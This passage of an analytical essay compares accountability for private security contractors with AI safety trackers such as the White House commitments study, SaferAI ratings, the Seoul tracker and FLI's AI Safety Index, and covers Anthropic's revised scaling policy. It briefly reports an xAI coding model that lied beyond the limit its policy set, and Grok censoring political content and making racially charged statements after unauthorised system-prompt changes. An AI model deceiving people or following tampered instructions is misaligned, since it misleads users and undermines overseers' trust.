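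The State Department had known about the staffing problems for two years. ArmorGroup took over on 1 July 2007, and the department sent its first formal warning, listing 14 deficiencies, on 19 July, according to an analysis for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The department warned the company again in April 2008, extended the contract that July, and threatened to cancel it in September. In March 2009, after its inspectors had found 18 guards missing from their posts, it told ArmorGroup of its "grave concerns". It then renewed the contract until July 2010. At a Senate hearing in June 2009, the subcommittee that oversees federal contracting presented the affair as a case study in mismanagement, while the department and ArmorGroup's parent company testified that the problems were over.

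The State Department moved faster after POGO's letter. Emails by Mills and Seiden (2015), which the department later released, show that by the evening of 3 September its staff were briefing Clinton on the contract and planning to check a detail from the letter. ArmorGroup removed most of the people involved in the misconduct and then lost the contract. In POGO's *Leaked email says ArmorGroup out as Kabul Embassy security contractor*, a deputy project manager at the guards' camp attributes the decision to "the unfortunate and embarrassing events that occurred here several months ago". The decision was not his, but the sequence of events supports his explanation. The department had tolerated exhausted guards and missing guards, and it changed contractors after the photographs became public.

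Congress had begun its own inquiry before POGO wrote, so POGO can't take all the credit. POGO's director, Danielle Brian, later testified before the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress had set up to examine contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan. She said in *Testimony of Danielle Brian before Commission on Wartime Contracting* that ArmorGroup's most senior managers in Kabul had reported similar problems to a State Department security officer in 2007 and lost their jobs the next day.

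POGO's success was also limited. It had asked for military supervision of the embassy guards in Kabul and Baghdad, and for the State Department to consider barring ArmorGroup and its parent company from federal contracts. In early 2013, after the department had replaced ArmorGroup, POGO published *A "Mutiny" in Kabul*, in which guards at the same embassy complained about security under a different contractor. The department had still not solved the problem of supervising its contractor.

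ICoCA's complaints process would have suited only part of POGO's evidence. The kitchen worker could have filed a complaint because he described specific conduct that harmed him, although ICoCA would probably have sent him first to a procedure run by ArmorGroup. ICoCA might have rejected complaints about shifts and cancelled leave as personnel disputes. POGO could publish all the evidence at once and address it to the one buyer who could end the contract. But the guards who spoke to POGO took a considerable risk, and some said that managers had begun hunting for its sources.

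### Objections to the code

In February 2013, civil-society groups set five conditions for a credible code in a statement to a drafting conference in Montreux (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association*). By those conditions, NGOs had good grounds for staying out of ICoCA when it opened that September.

They wanted the conference to settle the key issues, but the articles left ICoCA's board to write the procedures for certification, monitoring and complaints later. They wanted a complaints mechanism that would "truly ensure remedy for victims", but ICoCA can't award compensation. They also wanted independent external oversight. ICoCA's staff can start a field review on their own initiative, which partly meets this demand, but directors from the industry still help decide whether to punish a company.

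The groups had more success with their demand that governments hire only companies that follow the code. The articles commit member governments only to promoting the code in their contracting, but Switzerland has gone further. Its embassies in dangerous regions may hire only ICoCA members, which has persuaded a number of companies to join, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026). The groups' last condition was that everyone involved should treat the code as a step towards legal regulation. Switzerland has had such a law since 2015, but governments were still negotiating an international framework at the United Nations in 2025.

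Researchers have concentrated on the audits behind ICoCA's certificates. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), an article in the Business and Human Rights Journal, uses interviews, public data and direct observation of meetings and processes to examine whether auditing is an adequate way to make these companies take responsibility for human rights. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy on the use of force and has trained its guards in it, but auditing may be inadequate because the guards know when the auditor is coming and may behave differently on a night shift six months later. Certifying "systems and policies" also encourages cosmetic compliance, as ESG ratings do.

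ICoCA also monitors companies, handles complaints and listens to local NGOs, so in principle it doesn't have to rely on certificates, but it has little money for this work. Its 2025 budget was about 1.9 million Swiss francs, 6 per cent less than in 2024, while the number of companies has grown by nearly 18 per cent a year since 2022. The budget comes to about 10,700 francs per company for everything ICoCA does, including conferences, research and administration. A single visit to a remote mine could use up a large part of that. Much of the money comes from governments and from the companies' own fees.

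The NGOs have even less capacity for this work. During the year, 34 companies but only two NGOs joined ICoCA. The member NGOs come from 25 countries, so about three-quarters of the places where ICoCA's companies work have no local member NGO to notice abuses. Like the other directors, the NGO directors receive only their expenses, and NGOs that accepted substantial industry funding could lose their claim to independence.

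ICoCA acknowledges the problem. Its NGO members said they needed help documenting crimes and getting victims' cases to court, and in August 2025 it launched a three-year project, funded by the European Union, to help them in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria, Mozambique, Iraq, Colombia and Guatemala. The first workshop, held in Lubumbashi, Congo, the month before the launch, trained 20 people from ten organisations. If the project works, its main effect may be to send more cases to court, where judges can order the remedies that ICoCA can't.

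### Companies that never join

ICoCA has no power over non-members. This is a modest limitation in Iraq, where most of the larger security companies have joined, but a severe one elsewhere. When the Ugandan business of G4S, a multinational security company, gained certification in 2024, G4S (2024) said it was the only certified company among about 300 in the country.

The most serious recent accusations against private guards concern two American contractors in Gaza. In 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, backed by the United States and Israel, replaced more than 400 aid points coordinated by the United Nations with four large, guarded sites. According to Edith Cowan University's *Humanitarian relief failure in Gaza* (2026), one contractor, Safe Reach Solutions, handled security logistics, while the other, UG Solutions, secured the sites and dealt directly with Palestinians. In earlier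 aid operations, security contractors had mostly accompanied or supported aid workers who remained in charge, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026).

UG Solutions was only two years old. During a truce early in 2025, it had offered American special forces veterans at least $1,100 a day to staff a checkpoint in Gaza, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Involvement of US private security firm in Gaza checkpoint sparks concerns*. That summer, two contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues at the aid sites had used live ammunition and stun grenades against Palestinians waiting for food (Africanews, *US contractors say colleagues fired live ammunition at Palestinians seeking food*, 2025). The foundation had defended its use of private security as a way to keep aid from Hamas and criminal groups, according to L'Orient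 Today's *Swiss authorities exploring probe into US-backed Gaza aid group*.

If the contractors' accounts are accurate, guards broke the code's limits on firing at people. But neither company is known to have joined ICoCA. Without membership, ICoCA had no commitment to enforce and could not take up a complaint from a Palestinian with a gunshot wound. It could still have criticised the companies publicly, urged them to join or pressed its member governments, which include the United States, but it does not appear to have made any public statement about either company.

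Membership in ICoCA might not have changed much. The association would have needed permission to enter Gaza for a field review, and its board would have needed votes from at least two government directors, one of whom represents the United States. Even if the board had expelled UG Solutions, the foundation could have kept employing it. Expulsion works only when a company's clients insist on membership, and the foundation had ignored the United Nations' objections when it chose its contractors.

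NGOs turned to the law instead. In May 2025 TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation and one of ICoCA's partners in the European Union project, asked the Swiss authorities to look into the foundation, which had a Swiss branch. One of its two submissions relied on the Swiss law on private security services abroad. In June it and 14 other organisations publicly warned both contractors that they could face criminal and civil liability for complicity in war crimes. The warning, International Commission of Jurists' *Human Rights, Legal Organizations Warn Privatized “Humanitarian” Operators in Gaza* (2025), did not mention the security code.

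The Swiss commercial registry gave the foundation's branch 30 days to meet the legal requirements for foundations or face measures that could include liquidation. TRIAL International complained in *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation’s Swiss Branch Given 30 Days to Comply* (2025) that the foreign ministry still had not said whether the foundation was complying with the security law. The ministry's report on how it applied that law in 2025 doesn't mention the foundation either.

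The foundation closed after the ceasefire of October 2025. That month UG Solutions announced that it would keep working in the region, The Intercept (2025) reported. A source told Middle East Eye that in 2026 the company was negotiating a new role in Gaza with the Board of Peace, the body President Trump set up to oversee the territory.

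## How do AI trackers turn a safety pledge into a score?

The private security association could do nothing about the guards in Gaza because their employers had never joined it. AI trackers don't require membership, so they can grade any company that publishes something about its safety work, and the company has no vote on the result. OpenAI scored 83 per cent in one project and 33 per cent in another, but the scores don't conflict because the researchers measured different things.

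*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public proof that companies had kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, rated the wording of safety frameworks. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker (2025) checked whether companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and graded them. The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It grades companies' safety practice in general, including in areas where they have made no promises.

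| Project | What it measures | Companies | Evidence | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Public proof that companies kept promises | 16 | Companies' own documents, to December 2024 | Percentage of 30 indicators |
| SaferAI ratings | Wording of safety frameworks | 12 | The frameworks alone | Weighted percentage over 65 criteria |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether companies fulfilled the Seoul pledge, and how well | 16 | Published policies, February 2025 | Letter grade |
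| AI Safety Index | Safety practice in general | 9 | Company documents, outside tests, press reports and a survey, to June 2026 | Letter grades from a panel |

### The White House study

Nine more companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments, and Apple was the last, in July 2024. The three-page text sets no test for whether a company has kept its commitments. For example, it commits companies to "protecting children" without specifying how or from what.

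Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the text. The researchers searched the companies' blog posts, technical reports, policies and other public documents for evidence, with some help from an AI search tool. They excluded leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024. A company got a 1 if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 if the researchers found too little evidence or none. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

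The seventh commitment, on research into AI's risks to society, has four indicators:

- The company empowers its trust and safety teams.
- It advances AI safety research.
- It advances privacy.
- It protects children.

Microsoft's documents earned it the last three of the four points. To earn the first, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers found no such evidence for Microsoft, so it scored 75 per cent. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Salesforce got the same score for the same reason. Only Google and Inflection earned the first point, with evidence such as trust and safety assessments before a model's launch. Google also earned the other three, so it scored 100 per cent.

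The researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Microsoft's score of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it kept three-quarters of its promise.

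Across all 30 indicators, the companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, meeting four (13 per cent), though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They averaged 17 per cent there. The scores reflect what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so they don't show how the same companies behave in December 2026.

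The 17 per cent figure also depends on Palantir's score, which the study reports inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for securing model weights, but the table of scores shows it with all three points. Counting those points raises the average to 23 per cent, a figure that also appears in the study's results. The overall mean of 53 per cent includes Palantir's three points, but would be less than one percentage point lower without them.

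Wang and colleagues gave every indicator the same weight, so a commitment with more indicators has more influence on the total. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, while two cover rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google came third overall with 77 per cent and Microsoft fourth with 73. If each commitment counted equally, Google would have 72 per cent and Microsoft 74, and the two would change places.

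Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged about 84 per cent. Every company also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium set up by the United States government.

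The score for securing model weights may be too harsh. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero because it disclosed nothing about it, and publishing too much detail might help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues accept this point but reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators. Other companies could therefore probably disclose more without weakening their security.

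### Grading the text of a framework

SaferAI rates what a company has promised, not whether it kept the promise. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They ignored everything else the companies had published. This made the comparison fairer to small companies, which publish less research. It also limited the ratings to documents that bind a company in future, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned.

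Under one criterion, a company should state the greatest harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk. It could give a number of deaths for biological weapons, or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0 per cent. A bare acknowledgement gets 10 per cent, a partial treatment 25 and a moderately detailed one 50, on a scale that goes up to 100. Companies lose points for vague language, so one that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that promises to take it.

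The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent on these, for an average of 34 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI followed with 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 per cent.

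These percentages are low partly because the researchers chose a very demanding standard, which they describe as an aspiration based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. This is a more useful benchmark for a watchdog, because a company can't easily dismiss a promise as impractical when a competitor has already made it.

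A well-written framework doesn't show that the company follows it. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results. SaferAI's rating of xAI doesn't account for this, and wouldn't account for the coding model that lied more often than xAI's policy allowed. The rating also can't show whether a promise is badly designed, because a company earns credit for setting a threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

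The ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. FLI refers to a July 2026 update of SaferAI's ratings, so the percentages here are for earlier frameworks.

The Seoul commitments had a deadline of 10 February 2025, which made compliance easier to check. The Midas Project assessed the signatories' progress on five components of the pledge. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks the tracker's results down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

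Six companies also got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so no company that had fully met the commitments got more than that. The grades evidently reflect the quality of a policy as well as its existence, and the Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time, but deciding whether its thresholds are too vague takes judgement. A single letter combines the two, so a reader who sees a C can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept a weak one. ITU's breakdown is more useful for telling these apart.

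### The AI Safety Index

FLI's index covers much more than pledges. The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers how a company prepares to control systems that could match or exceed human abilities. One of the 37 indicators is adherence to the Seoul commitments. Others cover a model's results on external safety tests, whistleblower protections, and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

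FLI's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a 35-question survey, which five completed. Seven experts in AI and its governance then reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They did not score the indicators one by one, and FLI set no fixed weights, so one reviewer might give the most weight to testing by outsiders and another to a company's own experiments.

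FLI converts the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes 0.3 away. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Anthropic's published letters convert as follows:

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Value |
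|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but FLI published a score of 2.66. The published score is higher because FLI averages the exact domain scores, whereas its letter grades are rounded down. For example, Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 received a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). A domain score of 2.69 would likewise appear as a C+ and count as only 2.3 in the calculation above.

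The next table gives all nine companies' results alongside scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai, a Chinese company, signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

| Company | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | Yes |
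| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Rounding scores down to letter grades can make a small difference look important. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, although its score fell by only 0.03. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Readers are likely to see the letters first. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the letters alongside the reviewers' finding that four companies had weakened pledges to pause development.

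One reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. If three reviewers graded Anthropic on a domain and one of them had given it a B instead of a C, its domain score would have been a third of a point higher and its overall score about 0.06 higher, enough for a B-. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed about a company.

A score may also change because the index has changed. For the 2026 edition, FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. Its score fell by 0.52, far more than OpenAI's. Some of that fall probably reflects xAI's conduct, but the scores alone don't show how much.

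A company can get an F from FLI without having broken a promise. Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F on safety frameworks, but Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework, whereas DeepSeek had never signed. Z.ai, which had signed and published nothing, got a D- in the same domain, and so did Alibaba, which had not signed. FLI attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies largely to the regulations they operate under. Grading companies the same way whether or not they made a promise may be the right way to judge which is more dangerous, because a missing framework is a problem in either case. The Seoul tracker is a better guide to which companies keep their word.

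### Silence, unchecked claims and disagreement

The White House study gives a promise a zero if the company publishes no evidence of keeping it, just as if the company had broken it. Suppose that one company does 24 of the 30 things it promised but documents only 15, while another does 18 and documents them all. The first scores 50 per cent and the second 60, although the first did more. Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that companies control their own scores because they decide what to publish. They add that the commitments were highly public and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Another argument for the rule is that without it, a company could protect its score by publishing less. But a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept it privately, so a watchdog couldn't justify reporting every zero as a breach.

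FLI sometimes drops the question instead. Its index doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. No company loses marks for that secrecy, but the index also leaves one of the promises made to the White House unchecked. On other subjects, FLI grades what it can find, and it acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

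The survey was supposed to reduce this problem. The five companies that answered it took the top five places in the 2026 index. Their answers may have given reviewers more to credit, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to reply. Answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which replied, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not, so even a small benefit from replying could have decided their order.

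FLI says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It does have some evidence that companies don't control, such as investigative journalism and the results of safety tests designed by Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. But a model can do well on a standard test and still harm people in ways the test doesn't cover, so FLI treats good results as a minimum and expects that it understates the real harm.

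Wang and colleagues had only the companies' own documents, but they did not accept every claim in them. Salesforce said its programme of rewards for finding security flaws satisfied the commitment on outside reporting. The researchers gave it no point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. This kind of check can expose an inadequate claim, but it can't show that a claim is false unless the company contradicts itself in public.

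Even yes-or-no questions leave room for disagreement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. Two people who scored by coin flip would agree about 50 per cent of the time, so the researchers' result was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the other 117 scores by discussion. OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so a different decision on a single disputed score could have erased its lead.

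Trackers can best defend against such disputes by publishing their reasoning. For each of its 780 scores, SaferAI provides the passages it relied on, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement. Wang and colleagues also released a justification for every score. A company that thinks it deserves a higher score can point to the exact judgement it disputes, and a journalist can decide who is right. FLI publishes its evidence in similar detail, but its reviewers grade whole domains, so a company can't tell how much any one practice raised or lowered its grade.

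### Where two trackers disagree

The percentages and scores in the next table are on different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Company | White House study | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

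The order is similar in all three. The clearest disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead, while FLI puts Google DeepMind ahead by 0.69, or more than two steps on its grading scale. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on how it models risks and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, and that Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the decision to the company. They also note that AI Lab Watch, another tracker that looks beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

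FLI's domain grades support this explanation. Google DeepMind did better than Meta in all six domains, but the gap was narrowest on safety frameworks (C against C-), the only domain that SaferAI also rates. The gap was much wider on current harms (C against D-) and information sharing (B- against D+). Most of the disagreement between the two trackers therefore comes from domains that only FLI grades.

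It doesn't explain why the two companies also changed places on frameworks. FLI used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence, but FLI's own reviewers did the grading and may have judged the same text differently. The companies were one percentage point apart in one tracker and one grade step apart in the other, so small differences in judgement would be enough to reverse their order.

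Both trackers rank xAI last of the five companies, but they differ on how far behind it is. On SaferAI's scale, xAI is four points below Google DeepMind. xAI's framework describes concrete ways a disaster might happen, and only Meta scored higher on that criterion. On FLI's scale, xAI is 1.36 points below Google DeepMind and gets a failing grade. FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. An investor who read only SaferAI's rating of xAI's framework would miss most of what worried FLI's reviewers.

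Agreement between trackers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. All of them depend heavily on what companies publish, and FLI borrows from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. If a company's documents made its work look better than it was, several trackers could repeat the same mistake. Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third in its ratings.

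## Have AI companies changed course because they were watched?

AI companies have revised their safety policies many times since trackers began grading them, and some revisions were improvements. A watchdog deserves credit for a revision only if the company acted after the watchdog's finding and probably would not have acted otherwise. Competition, new laws and the company's own plans could also explain a revision. No AI company appears to have said publicly that a score made it change a safety policy, so outsiders have to judge from the order of events and from comparisons between companies.

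### The February 2025 deadline

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first safety frameworks in the ten days up to the Seoul deadline of 10 February 2025, and xAI published a draft. The deadline almost certainly affected the timing.

The trackers' grades can't explain this rush, because the Midas Project announced its results nine days after the deadline. Companies may have acted partly because they expected somebody to check. But they had also made the promise at a summit hosted by two governments, and another summit was about to begin. Some leading developers had acted before there was a deadline. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy of September 2023 with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, before the Seoul commitments existed. Anthropic has an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates are consistent with its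 account.

The companies that missed the deadline are a better test of the trackers, which kept naming them in public. Six companies missed it, and ten months later six of the original signatories still had no framework for severe risks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, two of those six signatories had published other documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counted neither among the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026.

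Several companies met the deadline with commitments they could later avoid. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A tracker that recorded only whether companies had published a document would have listed both as fully compliant.

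### Late documents at xAI and Google

xAI's draft said that a final version would follow within three months. The date, 10 May 2025, passed without one, and the Midas Project pointed this out. xAI published its final framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

European law fits the timing of xAI's new framework better than the Midas Project's scrutiny does, though the scrutiny may have helped. FLI notes that the European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and that xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for meeting them. xAI had also drawn criticism in July for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. The new framework contained the limit on dishonest models that xAI appeared to exceed a week later.

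xAI responded more directly to embarrassment over its products. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, led it to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising to keep them up to date. When FLI finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the last update was from December 2025. The company may have had no changes to report, or it may have let the promise lapse. Users had seen the original failures for themselves, so xAI had a reason to act whether or not any scorecard existed.

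Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the safety of significant new models. When journalists and researchers complained, Google answered that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a card on 16 April, about two months before general availability.

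Google published the model card earlier than it had said it would, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that outside criticism sped a company up. But Google was also expanding access to the model that April, so it may have had its own reasons to publish. Critics then complained that the card lacked detail.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments with the release. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The letter can't have caused the model card's publication, because the card had come out more than four months earlier. The lawmakers were reacting to a missing document rather than a grade, and their complaint carried no penalty.

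### Answering the survey

FLI surveys companies about matters they have not made public, so their participation is a small test of whether they become more open when someone is grading them. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first. Five of the eight graded companies replied for the third edition, in December 2025. In FLI's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) describes all five as taking part "for the first time", but xAI had also answered the earlier editions.

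Five companies also replied to the fourth edition, in 2026, but FLI was by then grading nine, so the response rate fell from 63 to 56 per cent. xAI, which had answered the December survey, did not reply, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Because the total stayed at five, at least one company that had ignored the December survey must have answered this one.

xAI's reasons are unknown. It had answered three surveys and still had only a D in December 2025, so it may have decided that replying brought little benefit. It may equally have had worse news to report, or nobody assigned to the task.

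The survey has produced some new information. Meta and Google DeepMind have not published whistleblower policies, but FLI could assess the policies partly from details in companies' answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It also said that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. No other company explained how its external tests related to use by its own staff.

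Tegmark went further and told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. This is plausible, because whoever gathers a company's answers to the 35 questions may notice that a policy doesn't exist. But Axios reports no example of a decision that changed as a result, and Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

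The most expensive promise in any safety framework is to stop developing or selling a model until it is safe enough. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make biological weapons needed strong protection against misuse and theft by criminals. If Anthropic could not provide this immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until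 its security was good enough.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this arrangement. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances, and only if the model is "highly capable", which roughly means that it could double the pace of AI progress.

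| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't provide the required safeguards | Pause training, and withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is at the same level with weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same duties as in the first row | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
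| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Same duties as in the first row | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

The second row describes the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic could previously lower its standards in that case too, but only as an exception to a default duty to pause. Now it has that duty only if its competitors are far behind or behaving well.

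The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain. That promise did not depend on what competitors did. But the Seoul text allowed a company to change its approach if it published its reasons, as Anthropic did.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't control the total risk from AI. It says that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

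Anthropic gave three more specific reasons when it announced the new version. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company had only a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

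In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals against which it would grade itself. It has followed through on some of this. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, one of them by launching ambitious research projects on security (Anthropic, 2026). It also kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

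The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. One of FLI's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, started out critical and became more favourable. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep the promise on paper but use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

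Williams and Freund's argument is reasonable as advice to a company that has already decided not to pause, but it does less to excuse the earlier promise. They acknowledge that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed this. Employees, customers and governments may have trusted the company more as a result. Williams and Freund also concede that a real pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report in which a company admits high risk but justifies a release will not have the same effect.

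### Earlier revisions and later ones

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, two months before FLI's first index, so watchdogs did not start the pattern of rewriting. The company admitted at the time that it had completed some tests three days after the three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months and said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The new version also widened the exception for competitors' behaviour, which had originally covered only an "extreme emergency".

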